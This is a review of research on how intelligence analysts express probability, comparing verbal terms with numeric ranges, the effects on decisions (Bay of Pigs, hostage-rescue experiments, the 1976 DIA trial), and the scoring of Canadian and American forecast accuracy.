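Directive 203 at least gives its words numerical ranges, which readers could look up. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether they do. Their 924 participants were members of the public, just over half of them in Australia. Each read eight sentences from American intelligence reports containing "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" or "very likely", and gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writer meant.

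Some participants saw only the words. Others could click a link to the directive's table, or see the probability range by moving the mouse over the word. The rest saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)".

The researchers scored how much each participant's range overlapped with the official one. If someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, that range shares 10 points with the official 5 to 20, and the two together span 19 points, so the overlap is 10/19, or 53 percent. The average overlap was 32 percent with the words alone, 39 percent with the link, 40 percent with the mouse-over and 66 percent with the brackets.

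The link did poorly partly because people rarely used it. Only 47 percent opened the table, and those who did checked it for about two of the eight sentences. The mouse-over did no better, even though the researchers had added instructions about it after only 4 of 12 people noticed it in a pilot. Real readers wouldn't get those instructions. But even the participants who opened the table at least once averaged only 44 percent. They probably relied on the word's everyday meaning for the sentences they didn't check.

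An overlap of 66 percent still looks low for people who were shown the answer. This is partly because the scoring penalizes anyone whose range is narrower than the official one. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) rescored the same data without this penalty. Agreement rose in every format, and the advantage of the brackets remained.

Their own experiment had 1,202 participants, all adults from Canada or the United States. Everyone first saw NATO's five-band table, in which "likely" means 60 to 90 percent and "unlikely" means 10 to 40 percent. They then read an analyst's forecast that it was either "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, for some participants, die). The forecast expressed the probability as a word, a numerical range, or both, and participants could go back to the table before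 answering.

The two experiments can be compared on one simple measure, the share of best estimates that fell inside the official range.

| What the reader saw | Wintle and colleagues | Mandel and Irwin |
|---|---|---|
| Word, no table | 59% | – |
| Word, table a click away | 64% | 40% |
| Word, range on mouse-over | 65% | – |
| Word with range beside it | 82% | 69% |
| Range alone | – | 69% |

Putting the range next to the word improved results by 18 points in one experiment and 29 in the other. The effect in Mandel and Irwin's experiment was moderate by the usual statistical standard. The format accounted for about 8 percent of the variation in their measures of agreement, so readers still differed a great deal for other reasons.

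Mandel and Irwin also removed the numbers from the table for half of the people who saw only the word. This did not make their best estimates significantly worse, in the statistical sense. Even when the table included numbers, and people had read it moments before, the numbers had almost no effect on their estimates. Looking back at the table helped those who did, but they still did worse than people who had the range in the sentence.

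When participants saw only words, their median answer was about 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely", and more than a third of them answered within a point of 50. Mandel and Irwin suggest that some people cannot translate a probability word into a number, and about 11 percent did give 50 as their lowest, best and highest estimate. However, the forecast concerned *half* of the civilians, so some participants may simply have repeated the only proportion in the sentence. These answers are not enough to conclude that readers in general can't tell "likely" from "unlikely". In the CIA survey, 83 percent of analysts put "likely" within ten points of 70. When Mandel and Irwin left out everyone who had answered about 50, the effect of the format shrank by more than half but did not disappear.

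When readers saw only the word, their average best estimate was 20.6 points from the middle of the official range, compared with 14.1 when the range appeared beside the word. If the analyst's probability was in the middle of the range and correct, acting on an estimate 20.6 points away adds about 0.04 to the expected Brier score, and acting on one 14.1 points away adds 0.02. The width of the directive's "likely" band added only about 0.013 to the commander's expected score, so misreading the word is a bigger problem than the vagueness that the table allows.

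### Word lists built from readers' usage

If readers ignore the official definitions, a service could change them to match how readers already understand the phrases. Ho, Budescu and colleagues tried this in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* with 34 Canadian intelligence analysts on an intermediate course. The analysts rated how well each percentage from 0 to 100, in steps of ten, could replace each of eight phrases. The average ratings for each phrase form a curve that peaks at the number that fits best. The researchers set the boundary between neighboring phrases where the two phrases' curves crossed.

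They then checked the new list against the judgments of 27 British analysts. On average, 79 percent of these fell inside the new list's ranges, compared with 53 percent for the official American list and 56 percent for the British one of the time. For a list made by a simpler method, using only each person's best number for a phrase, the figure was 58 percent. The same approach, applied to climate scientists' probability words and tested with members of the public, raised agreement from about a quarter to between 40 and 50 percent.

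Much of the gain came at the ends of the scale. The directive reserves "almost certain" for 95 to 99 percent. The Canadian analysts' best number averaged 83.5 percent for "almost certainly" and 82.9 percent for "very likely", so they treated the two as practically synonymous. An official list that separates the two terms relies on readers noticing a difference that even analysts don't.

But this method has limits. If "almost certainly" covers everything above 85 percent or so, more readers' interpretations will fall inside the band, partly because it is wider, and the service will no longer have a word for a 97 percent chance. Fitting the average better also doesn't reduce the differences between individuals. The Canadians' best numbers for "likely" had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so a new definition would still be wrong for many of them. Ho and colleagues don't think that one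 list can serve every purpose.

### The case for words

The most serious objection to using numbers instead of words in intelligence reports is that the evidence is usually too thin to support a number. A lieutenant who reports a 63 percent chance of a crossing seems to have calculated it, even if she has only one scout's report and a hunch. Most writers also find words easier to use. Wark mentions another argument, that context always changes what a word means and that fixed definitions stop the language from adapting.

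False precision is a good objection to "63 percent" but a much weaker one to "about 60 percent" or "50 to 70 percent", which are clearly approximate and give the reader a better idea of how approximate. Alan Barnes, who introduced numerical probabilities in a Canadian intelligence unit between 2004 and 2011, used tenths, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Wintle and colleagues recount that his staff at first resisted the numbers, especially percentages, because they looked like scientific measurements. Barnes reported that people got used to the numbers and paid more attention to the judgments behind them. He was describing his own project, but it at least shows that a working unit can use numbers for years.

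To test the effect of context, Wark put some of the expressions into sentences from real intelligence documents. The most common answers stayed within ten points of those for the expressions alone. He used only one sentence for each expression, so this is suggestive at best.

Preference is a poor argument for words because it depends on who is asked. Mandel and Irwin cite several studies in which people preferred to send words and to receive numbers. They also mention that senders may prefer words partly because a vague forecast is hard to prove wrong, as Kent also suspected. Of the 37 captains in Samet's study, who would be both senders and receivers, 11 wanted any new scale to use only numbers, 18 wanted numbers and words, and 8 wanted only words.

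In both of the large experiments, readers who were bad with numbers were also worse at matching the official definitions of the words. A table of words therefore does not solve the problem for organizations that worry these readers will misunderstand numbers. Numbers also have an advantage in a coalition because they mean the same thing in every language, which NATO's own analysts pointed out as early as 1970, according to Samet.

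Readers can still misunderstand numbers, since "70 percent" may mean exactly 70, about 70 or at least 70. In "likely (55–80%)", the range defines the word "likely", but a reader could easily think it expresses how unsure the analyst is about this particular event. Mandel and Irwin would rather drop the word and use the range to express that uncertainty. An analyst who had studied a question closely could then write "60 to 70 percent", and one who was half guessing could write "40 to 90 percent". Ho and colleagues prefer to keep the word and the number together when the evidence is weak.

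People did equally well with both formats, so it hardly matters for comprehension who is right, as long as the number is in the sentence. "Sixty percent" takes no longer to say on the radio than "somewhat more likely than not", and software that drafts reports can easily print a figure beside every probability word.

### Does putting the conclusion first lose the caveats?

The rule of putting the bottom line up front rests on less evidence than its popularity might suggest. An older U.S. Army pamphlet on staff writing already called for the main point in the first or second paragraph. Suchan (1989), in *Investigative Report Writing*, notes that two prominent early advocates, Fielden and Dulek, had done no empirical research on the rule. They relied on internal IBM studies and the experience of senior executives.

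In the best-known experiment, from the same year, Suchan and Colucci gave naval officers a memo written either in the traditional bureaucratic style or in a "high-impact" style that opened with the main point. According to the summary in Booher and Waisanen's *Introducing Professional Writing Skills to Future Naval Officers* (2008), the officers who got the high-impact memo read faster, understood more and had less need to reread.

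However, the styles differed in many ways besides the order of their contents. The high-impact style also has headings, lists, short paragraphs, simple sentences, active verbs and a sentence near the top that previews the rest. Any of these could make a memo quicker to read, so the experiment is good evidence for the style as a whole but only weak evidence for putting the conclusion first.

A 1993 experiment by Rogers and Brown has the same difficulty. It measured whether Army officers followed a written instruction to pick up some additional materials. More officers did so when the instruction was in the high-impact style, which is useful but doesn't show that the style improved their judgment. *The Effect of High-Impact Writing on Decision Making* (Suchan, 1998) found that readers at a federal agency did not make significantly better decisions with high-impact reports.

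Booher and Waisanen describe no test of whether readers remembered the caveats. They list sentences with "many modifiers and qualifications" among the faults of the old style, a criticism they take from Rogers and Brown. Rogers and Brown were presumably objecting to clutter, but a lieutenant who learns that qualifications are clutter may well cut words like "unconfirmed" too.

In a 1989 study, Suchan examined about 120 reports from security-clearance investigations and watched the officials who decided on the clearances. These officials quickly recognized the standard paragraphs that investigators used for routine information, and skimmed them. Readers could easily skim a confidence level too if it always appears in the same words. That is a reason for the lieutenant to write "only one scout has seen anything and the light was poor", which her reader hasn't seen many times before.

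The missing experiment would be easy to run. A researcher could take a junior officer's eighty-word report, make versions that differ only in where the caveat appears, and ask a few dozen staff officers to each condense one version into a single line for brigade. Counting how many of those lines still mention the low confidence or the lone scout would take an afternoon.

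## Experiments and trials on whether stated uncertainty changes decisions

A commander can understand "likely (55–80%)" as the analyst meant it and still do what he had already planned. People who argue for clearer wording therefore often cite a decision that vague wording seems to have harmed. The usual example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed landing in Cuba in April 1961.

### A "fair chance" of success

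The CIA had recruited about a thousand Cuban exiles to land on the coast and help overthrow Fidel Castro. On February 3, 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, sent Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara an evaluation saying the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

*War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) describes how people remembered interpreting that phrase in different ways. Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the evaluation, said he had meant it as a warning, like a grade of C, and that the Chiefs put the odds at about three in ten. McNamara also recalled thinking the plan would probably fail. But David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, took it to mean the plan "should have accomplished the mission". Supporters of the invasion quoted the phrase in their briefing papers, and President Kennedy came to believe the Chiefs had endorsed the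 plan.

The evaluation called the arrangements for supplying the exiles "marginal at best" and warned that the Cuban Army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless a popular uprising or substantial reinforcements helped the exiles. The Chiefs also admitted that they knew the exiles' fighting quality only from second- and third-hand reports. "Fair chance" was the last of their seventeen conclusions, after all of these warnings. Officials still quoted it without them, so putting the conclusion last evidently doesn't protect caveats either.

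If Gray had written "30 percent", few readers would have taken it for an endorsement, but it is much less clear whether Kennedy would then have called off the invasion. McNamara read the phrase as Gray intended and supported the plan anyway. He said he had thought it unlikely to work, but the best chance the United States would get to remove Castro.

The phrase also described a different plan, the February one, in which the exiles would land near the port of Trinidad. Kennedy objected that this involved the United States too openly, and the CIA moved the landing to the Bay of Pigs, about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new plan "feasible" but less promising than the old one. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a telegram of April 13 largely settled Kennedy's remaining doubts. In it Jack Hawkins, a Marine colonel helping to prepare the exiles, wrote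 that his confidence in them had grown and that he expected them to overthrow Castro. The message was clear but badly overconfident, and a table of probability words would not have corrected that.

Most of the recollections date from after the failure, when people had a reason to remember having had doubts. Gray gave his figure of three in ten about fifteen years later. A witness at the 1961 inquiry, whose answers appear in the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record*, remembered the Chiefs giving the force "a reasonable chance of establishing a lodgment", which is more optimistic but refers to a more limited goal.

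The failure had many causes. The Cuba Study Group (1961), the official inquiry, traced the exiles' surrender to a shortage of ammunition. Castro's planes had sunk two supply ships on the first morning, one carrying ten days' reserve ammunition. He still had those planes partly because Washington had canceled an air strike planned for that dawn.

Fifty years later President Obama did ask for numbers. Before the 2011 raid on a compound in Pakistan, his advisers put the chance that Osama bin Laden was living there at anything from 30 or 40 percent to 95 percent. According to Friedman, Obama complained at the time that this gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". The raid's success doesn't show that numbers work better than words, because the way advisers expressed their uncertainty could not affect whether bin Laden was there.

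The claim that stating uncertainty more clearly improves decisions could mean that readers choose differently, that they choose better by some stated standard, or that events turn out better. A different choice can easily be worse, and a good choice can fail through bad luck. The experiments below mostly show whether choices changed.

### Giving readers numbers instead of words

False precision could give readers an illusion of rigor and lead them to act on thin evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) derives predictions from this concern. If it is right, numeric probabilities should make people more willing to act, exaggerate their reactions to good and bad odds, or make them less willing to wait for more information.

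The experiment included 208 students at the National War College, 199 at the Air Force's Air University and 1,458 members of the public recruited online. Most of the students were lieutenant colonels, colonels or naval officers of similar rank, and about a quarter were civilian officials. The War College students and the public read proposals for a hostage rescue, a drone strike and aid to local forces fighting insurgents. Each proposal came in a pessimistic, neutral or optimistic version. The Air University students read only the neutral version of the hostage rescue.

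In that version, the Islamic State is holding three American aid workers, possibly in a compound in Syria. The researchers randomly assigned each person to read the odds in words or in numbers. One group read that the hostages were "likely" to be there, that soldiers were "very likely" to rescue them alive if they were, that there was an "even chance" of American casualties, and that harm to civilians was "unlikely". The other group read 65, 80, 50 and 35 percent instead. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

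| Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words | War College | Air University | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral hostage rescue | −0.92 | −0.81 | −0.98 |
| All proposals and versions | −0.10 | – | −0.45 |

So numbers made people less willing to back the raid, the opposite of what the warning predicts, and more willing to wait. Among the Air University students, support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. That group's drop in support for the raid and rise in support for waiting were each about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. Numbers did not significantly increase support for any proposal, even in the optimistic versions.

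For officers, though, nearly all of this evidence comes from one hostage scenario. Across all three proposals, the War College students' support fell by only 0.10, which could easily be due to chance. The aid proposal showed no clear effect among them. The general claim that numbers make people cautious rests mainly on results from the public.

The researchers also matched words to numbers in a way that differs from how most people read the words. They divided the scale into seven equal bands and converted each word to a figure near the middle of its band. In a review by Mosteller and Youtz, which Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in their analysis, the usual reading of "likely" is 69 percent, "very likely" 85 and "unlikely" 16. On those readings, the chance that the hostages are there and come out alive is 0.69 × 0.85, or 59 percent. The printed numbers lower that chance to 0.65 × 0.80,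 or 52 percent, and more than double the risk to civilians, from 16 to 35 percent.

The people who got numbers were therefore considering a worse raid, and some of their reluctance may have been a sensible response to worse odds. This doesn't favor words over numbers, because if the analysts meant 35 percent, the people who read "unlikely" were too optimistic. But it suggests that numbers would sometimes make readers bolder. A commander who takes "unlikely" to mean a 16 percent chance of success may refuse an attack that they might have thought worth the risk at 35 percent.

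Readers can also combine odds when they are given as numbers. If one condition for the raid is "likely" and the other "very likely", the raid has little better than an even chance of success, but readers have to multiply the probabilities to see this because the two phrases sound encouraging together.

The study measured changes in opinion about hypothetical choices. It could not measure whether the choices improved, because the scenarios had no right answer, and Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that acting on incomplete information is sometimes correct.

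### Asking people to produce the numbers

The same War College students and a further 1,561 members of the public also judged for themselves how likely it was that 35 statements about world affairs were true. Thirty were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and five were forecasts. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer in percentages or with one of seven probability words.

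To compare the two formats, the researchers sorted the percentages into the same seven bands as the words, gave every answer in a band the same value for that question, and calculated Brier scores. Among the War College students, those who answered in numbers scored 14 percent worse on average, and among the public the gap was 11 percent. Under other scoring methods, the students who used numbers did 6 to 17 percent worse.

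Overconfidence explains most of the gap. The students' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50, compared with 19 points for the words, which is roughly the difference between saying 76 percent and saying 69. People who answered in numbers gave extreme answers more often, and the gap disappeared once the researchers allowed for the damage those answers did.

Using numbers seems to have hurt weak judges most. When the researchers left out the quarter of students with the worst scores, the gap shrank from 14 percent to 5 percent, and among the better half of students it was no longer statistically significant. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference between weak and strong judges, because if using numbers pushed some students into the worst quarter, leaving that quarter out removes part of the effect. Sorting the students by an earlier, separate test would have avoided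 the problem.

The words may also have improved calibration by accident. A student who was 93 percent sure may have avoided "almost certain" and chosen "very likely", which was scored as a lower probability than he believed. He would then have looked better calibrated even though his judgment was no better.

Producing numbers worsened the students' Brier scores by about 0.03 under the main method and by about half that under the gentlest. When Mandel and Irwin's readers saw a word alone, their misreading worsened the expected score by about 0.04, and putting a range beside the word cut this to 0.02. These figures are of similar size, but they come from different people and tasks, so they can't simply be subtracted. If an organization switches to numbers, its writers' less accurate estimates might offset much of the benefit of readers misunderstanding them less.

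The form could avoid this by letting the writer choose a word and printing the official range beside it. The lieutenant at the bridge would tick "likely" and battalion would read "likely (55–80%)". Friedman and colleagues did not test this combination, and it could fail if writers who see the range start treating the words like numbers. The researchers favor numbers on balance and expect training to reduce the overconfidence, since most of it came from the weakest judges.

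This part of the study had a clear standard, accuracy, but it applied to the students' estimates and not to decisions, since nobody acted on their answers.

### What a confidence level can add

If battalion must decide immediately and the lieutenant puts the chance of a crossing at 60 percent, then under standard decision theory it should compare the expected losses from acting and not acting at 60 percent, without asking how good her evidence is. Many people feel that limited evidence should also affect the decision, and Friedman and Zeckhauser agree that it matters when a commander has to justify the use of force. But knowing how good the evidence is has its most practical use in deciding whether to wait.

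Suppose the battalion commander has one reserve company, and moving it to the bridge would leave another crossing point open. He rates the harm of moving it needlessly at 7, in arbitrary units, and the harm of failing to stop a crossing at 3. He should then move it only if the chance of a crossing is above 70 percent. At 60 percent he keeps it where it is, with an expected harm of 0.6 × 3, or 1.8.

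Suppose a drone could check the road first. If it finds a column of vehicles, the estimate rises to 95 percent, and if it finds an empty road, the estimate drops to 10 percent. The chance of finding the column must be about 59 percent for these estimates to average to the current 60 percent. If the drone finds the column, he moves the company, with an expected loss of 0.05 × 7, or 0.35. If the road is empty, he leaves the company where it is, with an expected loss of 0.1 × 3, or 0.30. The flight reduces his overall expected loss from 1.8 to about 0.33, so it is well worth a short delay.

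In thick fog the same drone might move the estimate only to 65 or 55 percent. The commander would keep the company in place either way, so the flight would not help him decide. The lieutenant reports "60 percent, low confidence" on both nights. He needs her to tell him how far the estimate could move, how soon, and whether that would be enough to change his decision.

When intelligence officials first told Obama in the fall of 2010 about a compound where bin Laden might be living, he asked them to find other ways of learning who lived there. By the spring they had run out of methods, and every week of waiting raised the risk that the occupants would leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that the prospect of learning more was the only kind of uncertainty that had changed much, and that this change was decisive.

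In 2016, researchers tested whether officers distinguish between kinds of uncertainty. They gave 223 students at the National War College, nearly a third of them civilians, three short scenarios about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a ban on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. Each scenario gave one of two probabilities, 15 percentage points apart. It also said whether the analysts had little or much reliable evidence, whether they disagreed, and whether further investigation could substantially change their estimate. The researchers varied all four factors at random so they could separate the effect of each.

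The students rated whether to approve the action, whether to gather more information first, whether acting would be ethically problematic, and whether it would be hard to defend in public. Each of the four pieces of information affected at least two of these ratings. The prospect of learning more had its largest effect on willingness to wait, where it counted for twice as much as in any other rating. Disagreement among the analysts also mattered, in a less obvious way. These are the average ratings for waiting, out of seven:

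| | Investigation could change the estimate | Investigation would not change it much |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagreed | 5.32 | 5.01 |
| Analysts mostly agreed | 5.19 | 4.31 |

When the analysts agreed, the students responded much as the drone example recommends, and were clearly more willing to wait when waiting could teach them something. But when the analysts disagreed, the students wanted to wait almost as much after reading that more investigation would not help as after reading that it could. Friedman and Zeckhauser regard this as a sensible two-step rule. Judged by the value of information, it looks more like a mistake, because the hostages may be gone before the analysts resolve their disagreement. A defender could reply that a disagreement shows somebody has missed something, which an hour's discussion might find. Even in the bottom right corner, where waiting had least to offer,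 the average was slightly above the middle of the scale.

This experiment again measured stated choices about imaginary cases. It comes closer to testing whether those choices were good, because the theory predicts which information should affect the decision to wait. However, the researchers did not mark any answer right or wrong, and they warn that a survey leaves out the pressures of a real decision.

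The students read separate sentences about evidence, disagreement and the prospect of learning more, and never saw the words "low confidence". The results therefore support giving commanders those sentences, not a one-word label that merges them. A report can be weak on one count and strong on another. In a second experiment, Friedman and Zeckhauser asked 1,000 members of the public to rate their own political forecasts on all three counts, using five-point scales. People gave the same rating for all three only 17 percent of the time, and a quarter of the time their ratings were at least three points apart. The differences depended consistently on the question, so they weren't just careless answers. Untrained people can evidently make these distinctions, although the experiment did not check whether the forecasts people called changeable later changed.

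So the lieutenant helps battalion more by saying "a drone could settle it before 2100" than by saying "low confidence".

### The Pentagon's printed percentages

In a 1976 trial with real reports and real readers, the Defense Intelligence Agency printed percentages and letters for source quality. Senior officials had pushed for the trial. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, had complained for more than a year about vague phrases in intelligence reports, and the agency's leaders were frustrated too. One of them, Lieutenant General Samuel Wilson, argued that if weather forecasters could use numbers, analysts could do better.

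From January, analysts put the percentages and letters into the text of selected notices, appraisals and estimates. Marchio reports that most of the 128 readers who answered the agency's questionnaire thought the percentages increased their confidence in the information and in the agency's judgment. Some used the percentages to give their own briefings more credibility. The readers found statements of uncertainty most useful in reports on current events and less useful in long-range estimates.

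The agency treated this as a success. In July it began to put a percentage on every major judgment in its notices, and it had courses developed to train analysts and supervisors in expressing uncertainty. The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably continued in some form for another two years. In a 1978 review, the White House budget office noted that some Pentagon customers had singled out the percentages for praise.

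The survey shows that some readers liked the percentages, but not that the percentages changed or improved their decisions. Only 17 percent of the 750 readers replied, and those who disliked the scheme may not have bothered. No comparison group read the same notices with the uncertainty expressed in words. The readers' greater confidence isn't clearly a good sign either, because if the percentages were no more accurate than the old phrases, readers who trusted them more were misled by the illusion of rigor that critics feared.

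The agency could have found out by checking the percentages against events, but it did not do so consistently. Don Mathis, an analyst who wrote the notices at the time, told Marchio that putting percentages on judgments "did not always work well". He blamed the inconsistent checking and, in some cases, a lack of training. Other analysts in the trial raised the common concern about false precision. A CIA analyst who took one of the new courses found no support in his office for using what it taught.

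No document yet found explains why the percentages stopped. Marchio thinks the main reason was that their sponsors left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later, and the next director, Eugene Tighe, had already doubted that anyone could quantify uncertainty usefully. There was little demand elsewhere to keep the practice. In a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence across the government, nobody mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow. Congressional investigations, budget cuts and a series of foreign crises took up the agencies' attention.

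None of these reasons has much to do with whether the percentages helped anyone decide. The agency later reversed its position. Friedman and colleagues note that in January 2015 it told its analysts that it "does not condone the use of probability percentages in its products".

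## Scored forecasts from working intelligence units

The Defense Intelligence Agency stopped printing percentages without having consistently checked whether they were right. Few intelligence organizations score their forecasts. In *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), Abbot Smith of the CIA recalls trying to mark past judgments right or wrong and calculate a success rate, but finding it impossible. A few researchers have since scored such judgments, mostly by finding ways to handle vague wording.

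### How to score a report

Researchers first extract every statement about the future from the intelligence reports. They give each one a probability, either a figure the analyst recorded or one that readers infer from the wording. People who know the subject then judge whether the event happened, ideally without seeing the probability, so a confident forecast can't sway them. With a few hundred results, the researchers can calculate calibration, discrimination and the Brier score.

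A lieutenant's forecast that an enemy company "will likely cross the bridge tonight" is easy to score, because "likely" has an official range and someone can check in the morning whether a company crossed. Nobody could score "The enemy may become more active near the bridge," because "may" has no agreed probability and the forecast doesn't define how much activity would count as more.

The Canadian analysts whom Mandel and Barnes studied made 2,315 unconditional forecasts, about a third of which were too vague to score. In 372, the analysts used words such as "could" or "might", which were too loose to convert into a number. Another 381 had a number but described the event so loosely that the outcome was unclear. The study's main results leave out both groups. If analysts write more vaguely about things they understand less well, those results will overstate their accuracy.

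Vagueness also makes it harder for analysts to learn from their mistakes. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, suspect that analysts remember "may occur" as having meant "probable" if the event happened and "improbable" if it didn't. They had not tested this, but a numerical forecast would be much harder to misremember in this way.

Many analysts objected that scoring was impossible or unfair. One objection is that a good warning can prevent the event it predicts. Suppose a lieutenant forecasts an attack at a bridge. If battalion moves its reserve there and the enemy sees it and stays away, her forecast counts as wrong even though it was useful. Lehner and colleagues propose sorting forecasts by whether they affected events and comparing the groups. The problem is probably worse for a lieutenant than for a strategic analyst,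 because her report goes to someone who can change the outcome within hours.

### Fifteen hundred Canadian forecasts

The best-known scores come from a Canadian division covering the Middle East and Africa, where Alan Barnes had introduced numerical probabilities. Its analysts used a fixed scale of words and recorded the number behind each one, but left the numbers out of the finished reports. The scale had nine points: 0, 1, 2.5, 4, 5, 6, 7.5, 9 and 10 out of ten.

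Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes, and agreed on 90 percent of the 50 forecasts that both of them checked. The analysts had been on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score was 0.074, which breaks down as follows:

0.240 (variance of the outcomes) − 0.182 (discrimination) + 0.016 (calibration error) = 0.074

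The variance happens to be the same as for the imaginary officer who put 90 percent on ten reports, six of them true. The whole difference between his score of 0.33 and the analysts' score therefore comes from skill. The analysts' smaller calibration error accounts for 0.074 of it and their discrimination for 0.182. They also seldom hedged, as few of their forecasts fell between 40 and 60 percent.

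Most of the remaining calibration error was underconfidence. On average, the analysts' probabilities were nearly 8 points closer to 50 percent than their record justified. The gap was typically about 11 points for harder forecasts and 4 for easier ones, and it was larger for forecasts that mattered more to policymakers.

Senior analysts, who usually had more than four years in the unit, were better than junior analysts at distinguishing events that would happen from events that wouldn't. Given a random pair of events, one that happened and one that didn't, a senior analyst's forecast would have given the higher probability to the one that happened about 95 percent of the time, and a junior analyst's about 91 percent (counting ties as half). But the two groups were about equally underconfident.

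This comparison includes only 15 analysts, two of whom moved from the junior group to the senior one during the study. The statistical test treated every forecast as independent, so one or two gifted senior analysts could have produced much of the gap. The juniors also had little in common with a lieutenant in the field, because they were subject experts, normally with postgraduate degrees, and managers reviewed their forecasts.

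### Correcting underconfidence afterward

If a unit is always too timid by about the same amount, its managers can make its forecasts more extreme before sending them out. Mandel and Barnes tried this with a formula in which f is the original probability and t the corrected one:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

The correction amounts to turning the probability into odds and raising the odds to the power a. The best value of a for these forecasts was 2.2. A probability of 75 percent is odds of 3 to 1, and 3 to the power 2.2 is about 11, so the corrected probability is about 92 percent. A simpler version used only the points on the unit's own scale, so 60 percent became 75, 75 became 90, and 90 became 100. The typical gap between the stated probabilities and what happened fell from 12.7 points to 4.6.

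This improvement is less impressive than it sounds. Calibration error made up only 0.016 of the Brier score, so even perfect calibration could not have brought the score below 0.058. The simpler version also turns every "almost certain" into a certainty, and the American directive's table has no word for certainty. Mandel and Barnes chose the formula's power using the same forecasts on which they measured the improvement, so the formula would probably help new forecasts less.

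They warn other organizations not to copy the correction without first studying their own forecasts. If officers are overconfident, the correction could make their forecasts worse, for example by raising a 90 percent forecast to 99 percent when it should have been 57 percent. It could also backfire if readers already know that a unit is underconfident and adjust for it themselves, because the forecasts would then be corrected twice.

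### Were the questions too easy?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock had earlier found that political experts were overconfident and that even the best of them explained only about 20 percent of the variance in outcomes. The Canadian analysts explained 76 percent. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the two figures are comparable. Tetlock's experts did worst on long-range questions, often five years or more ahead, while 96 percent of the Canadian forecasts looked less than a year ahead. Over half of the Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0 or 0.01, meaning that the analyst had given the correct outcome a probability of at least 90 percent. Such scores take little skill when the questions are easy, as they are for a weather forecaster in Phoenix, where it rarely rains.

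Mandel and Barnes asked experts to rate how difficult the forecasts were, but the experts did so after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. The "harder" forecasts were also harder only in comparison with the unit's other forecasts.

The Canadian forecasts may have been easy, like forecasts of Phoenix weather, even though the variance of their outcomes was 0.240, close to the maximum of 0.25. The analysts could word a forecast to say that something would happen or that it wouldn't. Someone who expects nothing to change can write that a president will stay in office and that a neighbor won't invade. If both forecasts are right, the first event is scored as happening and the second as not happening, so two safe predictions produce a high variance.

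*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), by Mandel and Barnes, covered 3,622 forecasts. They could code only 2,013 of these and excluded the other 44 percent because of vagueness and other problems. The codable forecasts again showed very good calibration and discrimination, along with underconfidence. The key judgments at the top of the reports did just as well as the rest, which suggests that the analysts hadn't padded their reports with safe predictions. Forecasts at or below 5 percent or at or above 95 percent discriminated less well than the others, though they should have been the easy ones. Even when Mandel and Barnes gave all 1,609 uncodable forecasts a probability of 50 percent, the analysts still did much better than various guessing strategies.

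This is decent evidence against padding, but it doesn't show whether the unit's questions as a whole were easier than Tetlock's, because every comparison is between forecasts from the same kind of report. Tetlock and Mellers mention that the best teams in a large forecasting tournament with similar time frames scored about as well as the Canadians. So the Canadian scores are believable for events a few months away, but they are weak evidence about forecasts five years out.

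### American reports and a prediction market

American analysts rarely give numerical probabilities, so Lehner and colleagues had readers estimate them from the wording of forecasts. In a 2007 estimate on Iraq, for instance, analysts judged that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Five readers put the chance that this would hold at 70 to 85 percent, a range narrow enough for an average to represent the text. Two experts then judged the outcome, and one marked the forecast false while the other could not answer.

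They scored 144 forecasts from ten documents this way. Of the 34 events for which readers inferred a probability of 80 percent, 28 happened. Of the 15 for which they inferred 60 percent, 7 happened. Overall, the documents were reasonably calibrated and slightly overconfident. This surprised the researchers, who had expected analysts to have an illusion of accuracy. Only two of the documents were American intelligence estimates, and the other eight came from the commercial publishers Jane's and STRATFOR, so the study is better evidence that the method works than that American intelligence is accurate.

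In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) used a similar method on 41 classified reports, each produced by several analysts from several agencies. They turned statements from the reports into 99 questions, posted them on a market where intelligence staff bet points on events, and treated the market price as the market's probability. Five experienced analysts inferred the probabilities that the reports implied, though no single report was read by all five. On average, the market's probabilities were 30 percentage points away from the truth and the reports' were 42 points away.

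Both were poorly calibrated, as these figures show.

| Stated probability | Reports: share that happened | Market: share that happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 21% | 3% |
| 20–40% | 3% | 11% |
| 40–60% | 9% | 30% |
| 60–80% | 33% | 27% |
| 80–100% | 60% | 100% |

Fresher news doesn't seem to explain the market's lead. Most questions were posted at least a month after the report, but the lead was smallest for the questions with the longest delays, and it remained when readers updated the report's forecast with current events.

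The weak point is the readers, whose figures differed by 50 points or more on 22 of the 83 questions that more than one of them answered. They had also given their own forecasts just before reading. Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, reanalyzed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' own forecasts and the ones they attributed to the reports. Some correlation is natural, because a sensible analyst and a sensible report should often agree. But the reports also looked more accurate when the readers interpreting them were better forecasters themselves.

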